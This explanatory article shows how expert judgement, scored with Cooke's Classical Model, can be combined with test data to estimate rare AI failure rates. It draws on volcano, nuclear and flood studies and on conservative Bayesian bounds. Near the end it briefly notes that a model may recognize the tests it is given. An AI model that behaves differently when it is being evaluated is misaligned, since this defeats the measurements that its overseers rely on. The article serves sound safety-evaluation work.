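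*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tests Cooke's weights on panels of language models. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, although they were not the best on every measure. Their advantage was clearest when some models were unreliable, and equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong. This fits the results for human panels, where the benefit also depends on large differences in skill.

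### Volcanic hazard

Volcanologists have used the Classical Model for longer than almost anyone else. Cooke and colleagues describe it as a key support for decisions on the Caribbean island of Montserrat during an eruption they date from 1995 to 2018. Scientists there had to judge the chances of events such as a collapse of the lava dome, which could send hot gas and rock toward places where people lived.

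Willy Aspinall, who helped run the Montserrat assessments, usually sets the cutoff for statistical accuracy low enough to give every expert some weight. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory behind the scoring rule but says it has worked well in practice. A low cutoff also reduces the risk that poor answers to one or two seed questions will exclude someone with important knowledge.

Analysts can compare repeated forecasts about one eruption with what the volcano did, which cross-validation does not allow. Colson and Cooke say the Montserrat program has produced a wealth of data on expert performance, but they left it out of their 33 studies because many of the same experts served on its successive panels. Their count of 26 wins is therefore not evidence about how accurate the Montserrat forecasts were.

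The 33 studies do include three other panels on volcanoes:

| Panel | Experts | Seed questions | Held-out ratio (80% training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, Italy | 14 | 16 | 0.84 |
| Fissure eruptions in Iceland | 14 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Tristan da Cunha, South Atlantic | 18 | 17 | 2.57 |

Equal weights outperformed performance weights on the Italian and Icelandic panels at every size of training set. On the Italian panel, the leading expert's statistical accuracy was 0.23 and the equally weighted pool's was 0.52, so there was little to gain from favoring any expert. On the Tristan da Cunha panel, one expert scored 0.99 and received all the weight. The 16 studies added later include two more panels on the Vesuvius area, and performance weights appear to have outperformed equal weights on both.

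Nobody can yet compare the Italian hazard forecasts with a major eruption, because Vesuvius last erupted in 1944 and Campi Flegrei in 1538. The held-out ratios show only how well the experts judged quantities that scientists had already measured.

### Nuclear accidents

In the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Union jointly asked experts about the consequences of a reactor accident, such as how radioactive material would spread through the air. The panels answered seed questions, so Cooke could compare the two kinds of weights. Four of them were among the 13 studies that Cooke split in half. The scores below are statistical accuracy multiplied by information, for each half of the questions, with performance weights taken from the opposite half:

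| Panel | First half: equal | First half: performance | Second half: equal | Second half: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through the air | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.015 | 0.096 |
| Radiation dose inside the body | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| Transfer through soil | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.00015 | 0.00016 |
| Deposition by rain | 0.073 | 0.0002 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Performance weights won six of the eight comparisons, including both for soil, where the margins were tiny. The soil wins mean very little, because the pool's statistical accuracy was 0.001 or lower with either method, so a user should not have trusted its ranges. On the first half of the rain questions, performance weights reduced statistical accuracy from 0.11 to 0.0001. A count of wins does not show either problem, so an analyst should also report each pool's statistical accuracy.

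The weights were unstable even with many seed questions. The panel on spread through the air had 23 questions, and its leading expert received 77% of the weight. Cooke found that removing a single question could reduce that share to 41% or raise it to 100%.

These panels dealt with what happens after an accident. The NRC later studied how often pipes break, which can cause an accident. That study did not use performance weights, so it is not evidence for or against them.

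Estimates of core damage have been tested more directly. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Colson and Cooke describe as the first attempt to standardize the use of expert judgment, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study didn't use performance weights, as it came more than a decade before the Classical Model. The world's commercial reactors have since operated for a total of roughly 20,000 years, so the predicted rate implies about one core melt. Five reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

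A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so the five damaged reactors represent three separate accidents. At the predicted rate, the probability of at least three accidents is about 8%, compared with about 0.4% for at least five independent ones. The study also examined only American reactors, and four of the five damaged reactors were in other countries. The record suggests that the estimate was too low for the world as a whole, but half a century of operation is not enough to show by how much.

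### What "validated" means

Evidence for the Classical Model comes almost entirely from its success on seed questions. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review reports that analysts later observed the quantities the experts had estimated in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006, and in none of the 33 that followed. This is hard to avoid, because people turn to experts when they cannot measure the answer.

The held-out tests justify scoring experts and giving less weight to those whose ranges are badly wrong, but they don't justify quoting a performance-weighted estimate of a one-in-a-million failure as though someone had tested it at that rate.

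AI developers could test the method on real targets much sooner than nuclear engineers can. A model with a billion uses a month and a failure rate of one in a million will fail about 1,000 times a month. A developer could record the experts' forecasts before release, calculate both pools, and compare them with the rate that reviewers confirm afterward. The developer would still learn little about failures so severe that one would be a catastrophe, and for those would have to keep relying on seed questions about less serious events.

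## Combining expert estimates with test data

An analyst may have two estimates of the same failure rate, one extrapolated from tests and the other pooled from experts. Bayes' rule can combine them, with the experts' distribution as the prior and the test results as the likelihood. Touzet and colleagues describe this as a way to get a more robust estimate of AI risk from limited data. The closest worked example comes from flood forecasting, where the events that matter most are also far outside the measured range.

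### The Meuse study

The strictest Dutch flood safety standards allow one flood in 100,000 years, but measurements on the tributaries of the river Meuse go back only 30 to 70 years. In July 2021, the Meuse reached the highest peak flow ever measured at Borgharen, near the Dutch border. Dutch authorities set design conditions with a model called GRADE, and its simulation of 50,000 years of summer flows had never exceeded that peak.

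Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2024), in *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes*, set out to estimate the river's 1,000-year discharge, the flow that it exceeds once in 1,000 years on average. They worked in five steps:

1. In July 2022, seven experts met for a day and gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the 10-year and 1,000-year discharges of ten tributaries.
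2. The 10-year discharges were the seed questions, because the researchers could calculate them fairly reliably from measurements. They scored the experts with the Classical Model and used the scores to pool the 1,000-year estimates.
3. For each tributary, they assumed that the highest flow of each year follows a generalized extreme value distribution. It has three parameters, for location, scale and the shape of the tail.
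4. They fitted the three parameters with Bayes' rule, using the pooled 1,000-year estimate as a prior and the yearly peaks as data.
5. They added up nine of the tributaries, allowing for the tendency of neighboring rivers to flood together, to get the discharge at Borgharen.

Step 4 uses this formula:

posterior(θ) ∝ L(θ) × g(q(θ)) × h(ξ)

Here θ is the three parameters, and L(θ) is the probability of the measurements given those parameters. The parameters also imply a 1,000-year discharge, q(θ), and g is the experts' pooled density for that discharge. The last factor, h, is a mild prior on the shape parameter ξ, taken from earlier hydrological research. A candidate curve therefore gets a high posterior probability if it fits the measurements and implies a 1,000-year discharge that the experts consider likely.

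The measurements determine the location and scale parameters fairly well. The experts' estimate mainly affects the shape parameter, which controls how quickly floods grow as they become rarer. *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values* (Bousquet and Keller, 2017) calls the choice of this parameter a major issue in the analysis of extremes, because such studies usually have few observations. Rongen and colleagues asked for discharges instead of the shape parameter because hydrologists are used to thinking about discharges.

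The experts received maps, rainfall statistics and the shapes of past flood waves, but not the measured discharges. This kept their estimates largely separate from the data in step 4.

### What the experts and the measurements contributed

The experts' scores differed enormously:

| | Statistical accuracy | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert D | 0.68 | 0.63 | 63% |
| Expert E | 0.19 | 1.26 | 36% |
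| Expert G | 0.006 | 1.23 | 1% |
| Expert A | 0.0008 | 1.53 | 0.2% |
| Expert B | 0.0005 | 1.63 | 0.1% |
| Expert F | 0.0005 | 1.30 | 0.1% |
| Expert C | 0.00000002 | 1.87 | 0% |
| Pool, performance weights | 0.68 | 0.66 | |
| Pool, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.55 | |

Most of the experts underestimated the floods, and many true values were above their 95th percentiles. Even so, the equally weighted pool did almost as well as the performance-weighted one. With ten seed questions, moving one true answer across a median can change the statistical accuracy from 0.68 to 0.49. The performance-weighted pool also had an advantage because it was scored on the same questions used to set its weights.

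The experts were scored on their estimates of 10-year floods, so the scores could not measure how well they extrapolated to 1,000-year floods. Experts D and E both scored well and shared nearly all the weight, but they extrapolated very differently. Expert D's 1,000-year estimates were between 1.6 and 7 times the 10-year ones, depending on the tributary, while expert E doubled the 10-year estimate for every tributary.

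Rongen and colleagues then compared three versions of the model. The version that used only measurements gave accurate tributary curves for floods of the size in the record, but its uncertainty grew quickly for larger floods. Its 95% range for the 1,000-year discharge at Borgharen ran from 4,000 to about 9,000 cubic meters per second. Discharges at both ends of this range would cause serious flooding, and above 6,000 the model becomes doubtful because water would already be spilling over upstream.

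With expert estimates alone, the tributary curves were very uncertain for ordinary floods and less so for extreme ones. Curves that combined the estimates with data were accurate within the record and had a narrower range beyond it. The combined 1,000-year estimate for Borgharen was similar to GRADE's, though somewhat higher and less certain.

These comparisons do not separate the effect of the measurements from the effect of the weights, because the experts-only version used equal weights and the combined version used performance weights. Rongen and colleagues say that equal weighting was the main reason the experts-only ranges were wide. It also raised the experts-only estimate of the ratio between the flow at Borgharen and the sum of the tributaries. As a result, the combined estimate for Borgharen did not fall between the other two. A version with performance-weighted experts and no measurements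 would have shown how much the measurements added.

### What the Meuse study did not test

Nobody knows the true 1,000-year discharge of the Meuse or of any other river, so the study shows that the combined estimate is more precise and looks credible, but not that it is more accurate. Agreement with GRADE is weak support for its accuracy, since GRADE had not predicted the 2021 flood and its published statistics did not yet include it. The researchers advise against using the comparison to judge correctness.

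The experts also answered a year after the flood, and they all knew about it. This knowledge probably affected their estimates, so the study does not show whether the same panel would have warned of such a flood in 2020.

### Earlier studies with a single expert

Using an expert's view of extremes as a prior is an older idea. Coles and Tawn (1996), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Extreme Rainfall Data*, combined 57 years of daily rainfall from one gauge in south-west England with the judgment of one hydrologist. The resulting 95% interval for the 100-year rainfall was about half as wide as a standard interval from the data alone.

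In *Prior distributions for Bayesian inference about extremes*, Colman (2024) describes asking the hydrologist for the 10-year rainfall, then for the increases from the 10-year to the 100-year level and from the 100-year to the 1,000-year level. The medians were 59, 43 and 100 millimeters. Asking for increases makes the answers less dependent on one another, because someone who sets the 10-year level too high would otherwise set all three levels too high. The hydrologist used the region's climate and the site's altitude, but did not look at the gauge's own record.

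A narrower interval is better only if the expert is right, and more data may never correct the expert's error. Coles and Tawn point out that if the prior concerns the extreme tail, and the analyst is estimating events more extreme than any observed, the data cannot outweigh the prior, however long the record.

Viglione, Merz and colleagues (2013), in *Flood frequency hydrology*, tested how much an expert's estimate stabilizes a forecast. In August 2002, the river Kamp in Austria had a flood three times as large as the second largest in 55 years of records. Based on a standard curve fitted to the earlier data, a flood that size would be expected less than once in 100,000 years. Fitting the curve again with the flood included changed the estimate to once in 340 years.

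The researchers asked a specialist who had built a flood forecasting model of the area for the size of the 500-year flood. The answer was 480 cubic meters per second, with a standard deviation of 80. They then estimated the 100-year flood with and without this prior, using the data up to 2001 and up to 2005:

| | Data alone | Data and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the estimate after the 2002 flood | 60% | 4% |
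| Width of the 90% range before the flood | 100% of the estimate | 44% |
| Width of the 90% range after the flood | 140% of the estimate | 38% |

Adding the expert's judgment made the estimate far more stable, but some of that stability probably came from hindsight. The 2002 flood reached 460 cubic meters per second. The specialist gave the estimate of 480 cubic meters per second years later, after discussing the river's past floods with the researchers. The "before" forecast therefore used a prior from someone who already knew about the 2002 flood.

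### A proposal for AI failures

No published AI study appears to have combined performance-weighted experts with tail extrapolation. Several come close:

- Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing a failure distribution from a similar technology, using expert judgment to add a heavier tail, and updating it as AI data arrive. This approach does not score the experts.
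- *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines test results from several domains with a whole set of possible priors, and gives upper and lower bounds on a model's failure probability.
- Murray and colleagues used Bayesian methods to fit a curve to their experts' estimates of malware risk, but the estimates came from a simple average of the experts, with no failure data.

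Jackson and colleagues think combining experiments, incident records and expert judgment will be desirable, but they call how to do it an open problem. The following adaptation of the Meuse method is therefore an untested proposal.

| Meuse study | Possible equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Yearly peak flow of a tributary | Failure probability of a query, for one kind of use |
| 30 to 70 yearly peaks | A few thousand tested queries |
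| 10-year discharge (seed question) | Measured failure probability of the 1-in-1,000 query |
| 1,000-year discharge (target question) | Failure probability of the 1-in-1,000,000 query |
| Generalized extreme value distribution | The Gumbel tail, with the shape allowed to vary |
| Sum of the tributaries | Total over all kinds of use, weighted by their shares |

The earlier worked example of the Gumbel-tail method shows what the experts could add. Its two test points fit a straight line and also fit curves that bend up or down. Suppose that these three shapes are equally likely given the tests, and that the experts' pooled estimate for the 1-in-1,000,000 query has a median of 0.02 and a 95th percentile of 0.1. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities change as follows:

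| Shape of the tail | Forecast at one in a million | Probability from tests | Probability with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bends down (ξ = −0.2) | 0.008 | 33% | 52% |
| Straight (ξ = 0) | 0.054 | 33% | 48% |
| Bends up (ξ = 0.2) | 0.51 | 33% | 0.3% |

The experts have almost ruled out the most dangerous curve, although the tests contain no evidence against it. This is useful if they understand why the worst queries are unlikely to be that bad. If they are overconfident, their judgment hides the main risk, and several thousand more ordinary test queries might not reveal the mistake.

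Unlike hydrologists, AI developers can measure some very rare rates, so they can score experts on the extrapolation itself. In a seed question, developers could give experts the failure probability of the 1-in-1,000 query for one behavior and ask them to estimate the probability for the 1-in-100,000 query. This would test the kind of judgment on which experts D and E differed.

Analysts also need to decide how detailed their questions to experts should be. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2022), in *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, asked experts about dikes along the Rhine in two ways. When the experts estimated the river flow at which at least one dike would fail, their answers implied a failure probability between 1 in 30 and 1 in 17,000 a year, which the researchers considered plausible. The experts also judged how wrong existing models were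 about each way a dike can fail, and the researchers applied those corrections to 525 dike segments. Most of the resulting probabilities for the whole system were implausibly high.

Rongen (2024), in *Evidence-Based Expert Judgment in Flood Risk*, adds that the experts with the best scores lacked the technical knowledge to judge every way a dike can fail. An expert who is good at stating uncertainty about AI failure rates may likewise know little about a particular software tool or safeguard. This is another reason to ask for the overall rate as well as the separate steps, and to choose experts for each step partly for their technical knowledge.

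### Weighting two estimates by their precision

The full Meuse method requires a model of the tail. If the experts and the test data each already give an estimate of the same failure rate, the analyst can combine the two numbers directly. This is easiest in base-10 logarithms, where −5 means one failure in 100,000 uses.

Suppose that the tests give −5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the experts give −6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, Bayes' rule weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The precisions are 1 for the tests and 1.56 for the experts:

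combined estimate = (1 × −5 + 1.56 × −6) / (1 + 1.56) = −5.6

combined standard deviation = 1/√(1 + 1.56) = 0.62

The errors may not be independent. The developer may have written the test queries with the same threats in mind that the experts have read about, or both sources may use the same narrow definition of failure. If the errors have correlation ρ, the best weight for the tests is

(σ_E² − ρσ_Tσ_E) / (σ_T² + σ_E² − 2ρσ_Tσ_E)

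where σ_T and σ_E are the standard deviations of the tests and the experts. With ρ = 0.5, the weight for the tests falls from 39% to 29%. In failures per million uses, the results are:

| | Log estimate | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | −5 ± 1 | 10 | 440 |
| Experts alone | −6 ± 0.8 | 1 | 21 |
| Combined, independent | −5.6 ± 0.62 | 2.5 | 26 |
| Combined, correlation 0.5 | −5.7 ± 0.76 | 1.9 | 34 |

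At a correlation of 0.5, adding the tests hardly improves on the experts' precision. At 0.8, the formula would give the tests no weight, because it treats them as a noisier version of what the experts already know. As with correlations between experts, the analyst should try several plausible values for this correlation.

Most of the reassurance in this example comes from the experts' estimates, which lower the 95th percentile from 440 per million to 26. That reduction depends on the experts' standard deviation being right. If the true value is 1.6, the combined estimate should be −5.3 ± 0.85, with a 95th percentile of about 130 per million, five times as high.

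Cooke makes the same point about precision weighting in general. The method works well if the experts who give narrow ranges are also the accurate ones, which is not generally true in data from past panels. Before combining the estimates, the analyst should use seed questions to check whether the experts' ranges are wide enough, and widen them if they are not. The analyst should also check whether the range on the test estimate is wide enough.

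The formula also assumes that the test evidence forms a bell curve. A test with no failures rules out high rates but cannot distinguish between very low ones. For such a test, the analyst should multiply the experts' distribution by the likelihood of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ.

### When the experts have already seen the tests

Bayes' rule requires a prior that does not use the data; otherwise, the analyst counts the same evidence twice. Viglione and colleagues state this requirement.

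Suppose an engineer's own knowledge suggests a log10 failure rate of −7 ± 1. The engineer then sees test results of −5 ± 1, weights both equally, and arrives at −6 ± 0.71, which correctly combines the two sources. If the analyst takes this answer as a prior and adds the same tests again, the result is −5.7 ± 0.58. The estimated failure rate has more than doubled and its range has narrowed without any new evidence.

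In this case, counting the tests twice makes the estimate too cautious. If the tests had been reassuring and the engineer worried, the same error would have made the system seem safer than the evidence implied.

In principle, the analyst could subtract the tests' contribution from the engineer's answer. The precision of −6 ± 0.71 is 2, and removing the tests' precision of 1 leaves the original −7 ± 1. But this works only if the engineer gave the tests exactly the right weight, and people rarely know how much weight they gave to something they read.

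It is safer to choose one of two procedures before the panel meets:

- Withhold the results for the target behavior from the experts, and combine the two sources with a formula. The experts can still see results for other behaviors.
- Show the experts everything, including any tail extrapolation, and treat their answer as the final estimate. The analyst does not add the tests again.

The first procedure lets an analyst see how much each source contributes. The second makes fuller use of what the experts know, because they may notice that the test left out an important kind of use. An analyst can also use both by asking the experts for one estimate before they see the results and another afterward. If their estimate changes much more or much less than the formula implies, the experts should explain why.

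Developers' own engineers may have already seen the results, so the first procedure needs outside experts or a test that has not yet run. Weighting the experts can also cause double counting. In the Meuse study, Rongen and colleagues used the measured discharges both to fit the curves and to decide which experts got weight, so experts who agreed with the measurements had more influence on the result. They avoided this in their experts-only version by using equal weights. For AI failures, taking the seed questions from other behaviors would mostly remove the problem.

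### When the two sources disagree

Precision weighting gives a misleading answer when the sources contradict each other. Suppose that the tests give −3 ± 0.5, about one failure in 1,000 uses, and the experts give −7 ± 0.5, about one in ten million. The formula gives

−5 ± 0.35

The combined estimate is one failure in 100,000 uses, with a 95% range from about 2 to 49 per million. Each source alone gives less than a 0.5% chance that the rate lies in that range. The standard deviation has also fallen, because the formula depends only on the two sources' stated precision, not on how far apart their estimates are.

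Before combining two estimates, the analyst should therefore divide the difference between them by the standard deviation expected for that difference:

|m_T − m_E| / √(σ_T² + σ_E²)

where m_T and m_E are the two estimates. For the first example this is 0.8, which is unremarkable. Here it is 5.7. If both sources were right about their own precision and their errors were independent, such a large gap would occur by chance about once in 70 million cases. At least one of them is almost certainly wrong about something, and averaging cannot show which.

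Expert estimates and test results may disagree because they measure different things. For example, the tests may count every attempt to delete data, while the experts count only successful deletions. The tests may also use prompts that earlier models handled badly, or a grader that wrongly flags good answers. The experts may not know about a new feature. Jackson and colleagues say that when risk models give different results, the difference is informative because it can show which assumptions matter most.

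If the disagreement remains, the analyst can average the two distributions instead of multiplying them. The result has two peaks, one near each estimate, and still allows for the possibility that the more worrying source is right. With equal weights, the 95th percentile is about 4,400 failures per million, compared with 38 for precision weighting.

Viglione and colleagues explain that multiplication is appropriate when both sources describe the whole population, and addition when each describes a different part of it. Their example is estimating the weights of Italians. Studies of people in Rome and in Turin both provide information about Italians in general, so their results should be multiplied. If one study covers men and the other women, the results should be added. Similarly, if the tests cover ordinary chats and the experts have estimated failures in agentic tasks, the estimates of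 −3 and −7 do not conflict, and the overall rate is an average of the two rates, weighted by the share of each use.

### Scoring the statistical method as one more expert

Precision weighting relies on each source's stated uncertainty. The alternative is to score the statistical method on the same seed questions as the experts. Cooke explicitly allows this, noting that an expert in the Classical Model can be a person, a computer program or a combination of the two.

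For each seed question, the analyst runs a small test on a behavior whose true rate is known, extrapolates from the results, and records the method's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The Gumbel-tail method gives only a single forecast, so the analyst must construct the range. The analyst can draw many random samples from the test queries and repeat the forecast for each. This captures the noise in the highest scores but not the risk that the test missed a dangerous kind of query, so the range will often be too narrow. Alternatively, the analyst can set the width from the method's errors on past behaviors, which must not include the ones used for scoring.

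Suppose that ten seed questions produce these scores:

| | True answers in each interval | Statistical accuracy | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical method | 0, 4, 5, 1 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 58% |
| Pooled experts | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 42% |

The analyst then averages the two distributions for the target question with these weights. This gives very different upper limits from precision weighting. The 95th percentiles, in failures per million, are:

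| | Precision weighting | Average with scored weights |
|---|---|---|
| First example (−5 ± 1 and −6 ± 0.8) | 26 | 240 |
| Conflicting sources (−3 ± 0.5 and −7 ± 0.5) | 38 | 4,800 |

The average handles the conflict much better. It also penalizes a method for giving ranges that are too narrow, whereas precision weighting rewards it. However, averaging never lets two independent sources reinforce each other. In the first example, both point to a rate of about one in 100,000 or lower, but the average hardly improves on the 440 per million from the tests alone.

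No mathematical rule settles the choice. Cooke compares it to designing a bicycle, which has to obey Newton's laws but does not follow from them. For a release decision, the scored average is the better default because the analyst does not have to prove that the sources are independent. There is a good case for the narrower range if the analyst can show on many seed questions that the errors are independent and that the uncertainty given for both sources is accurate.

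Scoring the statistical method has the same weakness as scoring people. The method might do well on ten behaviors that fit its assumptions and badly on the target behavior. The seed questions should therefore include some behaviors with an unusual tail or a rare but dangerous kind of query.

### A test of the whole procedure

Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophes against past ones, because none has occurred. They suggest validating parts of a risk model when validating all of it is impossible. Developers could now validate the method for combining expert estimates with test data by applying it to less serious failures whose rates they can measure.

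Lorenz and Fritz have run part of such a test by asking language models to predict withheld benchmark scores. Their target was how often AI agents succeed at ordinary tasks, so the test did not involve rare events or tail extrapolation. A fuller version could work like this:

1. Choose 40 behaviors from several models and several kinds of use, with failure rates from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Fix the definitions and the grading rules.
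2. Measure each rate with a large sample and keep the results secret.
3. Randomly select ten behaviors as seed questions and reserve the other 30 for the final comparison.
4. Give the statistical method a test of 1,000 queries for each behavior. Ask the experts for percentiles without showing them these tests.
5. Use the ten seed questions to set all the weights, and then forecast the other 30 rates.
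6. Publish the forecasts before revealing the measured rates.

The measurements do not have to be very precise, since the forecasts may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a million independent runs produce about ten failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30%. The rarest behaviors would need the most runs, so the whole exercise would take at most about 40 million runs.

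The comparison should include at least six forecasts for each behavior:

- tests alone
- experts alone, with equal weights
- experts alone, with performance weights
- tests combined with equally weighted experts
- tests combined with performance-weighted experts
- the statistical method scored as one more expert

Using each kind of weight both with and without the test results avoids the problem in the Meuse study, where the weights and the data changed together. A second panel could give final estimates after seeing the test results, which would show whether experts combine the evidence better than a formula does.

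The simplest measure of accuracy is the error on a logarithmic scale, with underestimates reported separately. If the combined forecast and the tests alone were equally likely to be closer to the truth, the combined forecast would be closer for at least 20 of the 30 behaviors about 5% of the time. The analyst should also use a proper scoring rule. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a family of such rules for rare events, called Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which can score an estimate of zero.

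For safety decisions, the upper limits matter more than the typical error. The true rate should exceed the stated 95th percentile for only one or two of the 30 behaviors. If the limits are accurate and the behaviors are independent, five or more such cases would occur less than 2% of the time. If the true rate exceeds the limits 20% of the time, five or more would occur 74% of the time. Thirty behaviors are therefore enough to reveal limits that are far too low, but often not a smaller problem, such as limits that the true rate exceeds 10% of the time.

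## Setting a cautious bound when tests show few or no failures

Some panels cannot defend a complete distribution for a failure rate and may agree on only one statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below a target. Conservative Bayesian inference, which software safety researchers introduced in 2011, starts from such a statement. It finds the lowest confidence that any prior fitting the statement gives after the tests.

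### Finding the least favorable prior

Write ε for the target and θ for the panel's confidence that the rate is at or below it. After n independent tests without a failure, the analyst wants to claim that the rate is no higher than p, a looser limit than ε. Zhao and colleagues proved which prior is least favorable to this claim. With no failures, the argument has two steps:

1. The probability θ belongs to rates between 0 and ε. Of these, a system with a rate of exactly ε is the least likely to pass every test, so the least favorable prior puts all of θ at ε.
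2. The remaining 1 − θ belongs to rates above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the least favorable prior puts it all above p. Systems just above p are the most likely of these to pass, so it goes there.

Bayes' rule then gives the lowest possible confidence in the claim:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives, for small rates,

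n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Suppose ε is 1 in a million, the claim is a rate below 1 in 10,000, and the required confidence is 95%. With θ = 0.9, the logarithm is ln 2.11 = 0.747. Dividing by 0.000099 gives about 7,500 tests.

Zhao and colleagues worked through a similar case for self-driving cars. The claim was a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the target was a rate 100 times lower. The formula gives these requirements for 95% confidence:

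| Prior confidence in the target | AI tests without a failure | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 | 476 million |
| 50% | 30,000 | 273 million |
| 80% | 16,000 | 144 million |
| 90% | 7,500 | 69 million |
| Standard test with no prior | 30,000 | 275 million |

Compared with the standard method, a strong belief that the system meets the target cuts the testing by three-quarters, but a weak one increases it. Lowering the belief from 90% to 80% doubles the number of tests, so the panel needs a good basis for its figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, built and checked in similar ways, that turned out to meet the target. But AI developers have few comparable releases to count, and the models may differ greatly from one another.

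No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, here 1 in a million. The panel has said that the rate is probably under ε, but not how far under. A prior that fits this statement could give no probability to rates below 1 in 2 million. The lowest possible confidence in a claim that the rate is below 1 in 2 million is therefore zero, however many tests the system passes. For the analyst to support such a claim, the panel has to defend some belief about lower rates.

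### What one failure does

A single failure can make the same belief much less useful. The probability of exactly one failure in n tests is proportional to x(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, where x is the failure rate. This probability is small when x is very low, so the least favorable prior moves the probability θ from ε down to the lowest rate the panel considers possible.

The analyst therefore also needs a lower limit. If the panel in the AI example is certain that the rate is at least 1 in a billion, one failure raises the requirement from 7,500 tests to about 123,000, compared with about 47,000 for a standard test with one failure. If the panel allows for a rate of zero, the least favorable prior puts θ at zero. The failure then rules out that rate, and no further testing can restore any confidence.

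For the cars, Zhao and colleagues assumed the death rate could not be below one per 10¹⁵ miles. With that limit and 90% prior confidence, one death raises the mileage their formula requires from 69 million to about 1.6 billion.

These increases are large partly because the panel has specified so little. A panel that can also defend a realistic lower limit, or give a few percentiles, will need less testing after a failure. It should do this before testing starts, because after a failure it might choose a lower limit just to preserve the claim.

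### After the model changes

When a developer fixes the fault behind a failure, tests of the old version no longer apply directly to the new one. They are still useful evidence if the new version is probably at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to this case by adding a second belief, the probability that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's.

In the vehicle example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If we are certain the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. With a 1% doubt, it needs about 19 million more miles, and with a 20% doubt, about 170 million more. In the AI example, the same levels of doubt require about 2,100 and 19,000 additional tests.

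With a 20% doubt, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the panel had 90% confidence that the old version met the target and has only the comparison to support the new one. If the panel can directly defend the same 90% confidence in the new version, starting again takes only 7,500 tests.

More testing of the old version helps only up to a point. With a 1% doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, about 10,100 failure-free tests of the old version would make testing the new one unnecessary. After about 1.5 million, tests of the new version become necessary again, because that many failure-free tests suggest the old version was exceptionally safe, which makes it easier for the new one to be worse.

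The size of the doubt depends on the kind of change. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, discuss several:

- Bug fixes usually reduce the failure rate but sometimes introduce new bugs. The doubt should reflect how often similar fixes have made similar systems less reliable.
- An independent safety monitor that can only block unsafe actions should leave a subset of the original failures, so the doubt can be very small.
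- A stress test can stand in for the old version if it uses difficult cases more often than deployment will. The doubt is then about whether the testers correctly identified the difficult cases.

A new output filter for a language model resembles the added monitor, as long as the model itself does not change. Retraining is much harder to defend because it can alter behavior on any query. OpenAI's prompt sets built from cases that earlier models handled badly resemble the stress test, but those cases may not be the hardest ones for a new model.

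### When the tests may not be independent

The formula assumes that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if the assessor slightly doubts this. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate x and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test gives the same result as the first, so the chance of a run without failures is 1 − x, however long it is.

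They found that any doubt of this kind, however small, eventually reverses the effect of clean tests. The lowest possible confidence rises, reaches a peak, and then falls toward zero. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the result to panels with only a partial belief. If φ is the probability of positive correlation, and φ is no larger than 1 − θ, the lowest confidence is

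θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ + φ(1 − p)]

In the AI example with 90% prior confidence, this gives:

| Clean tests | No doubt | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| 50,000 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| 1 million | 100% | 97% | 87% |
| 5 million | 100% | 38% | 11% |

With a 1% doubt, the developer needs about 8,900 tests instead of 7,500. With a 5% doubt, confidence never reaches 95%.

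Confidence falls because a system with a failure rate of 1 in a million would very probably fail at least once in 5 million tests. If it does not, either its rate is far below 1 in a million or the tests are unable to show failures. The panel's statement does not support the first explanation, so the second becomes more probable. Salako and Zhao show that confidence no longer falls if the panel can defend some probability that the rate is exactly zero. They use the example of a simple reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident contains no faults, which few people could say of a language model.

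The steep fall after a million tests therefore comes partly from the worst-case method, but the warning behind it is sound, because a model may recognize the tests or a grader may always miss the failure. Once a developer has tens of thousands of results without a failure, planting known failures to check the grader is probably more useful than running the same test again.

A few isolated failures can even help in the long run. A mixture of passes and failures shows that the tests are not perfectly correlated, and Salako and Zhao find that confidence can then keep rising toward certainty. This takes many more tests, and still more if the failures come in clusters.

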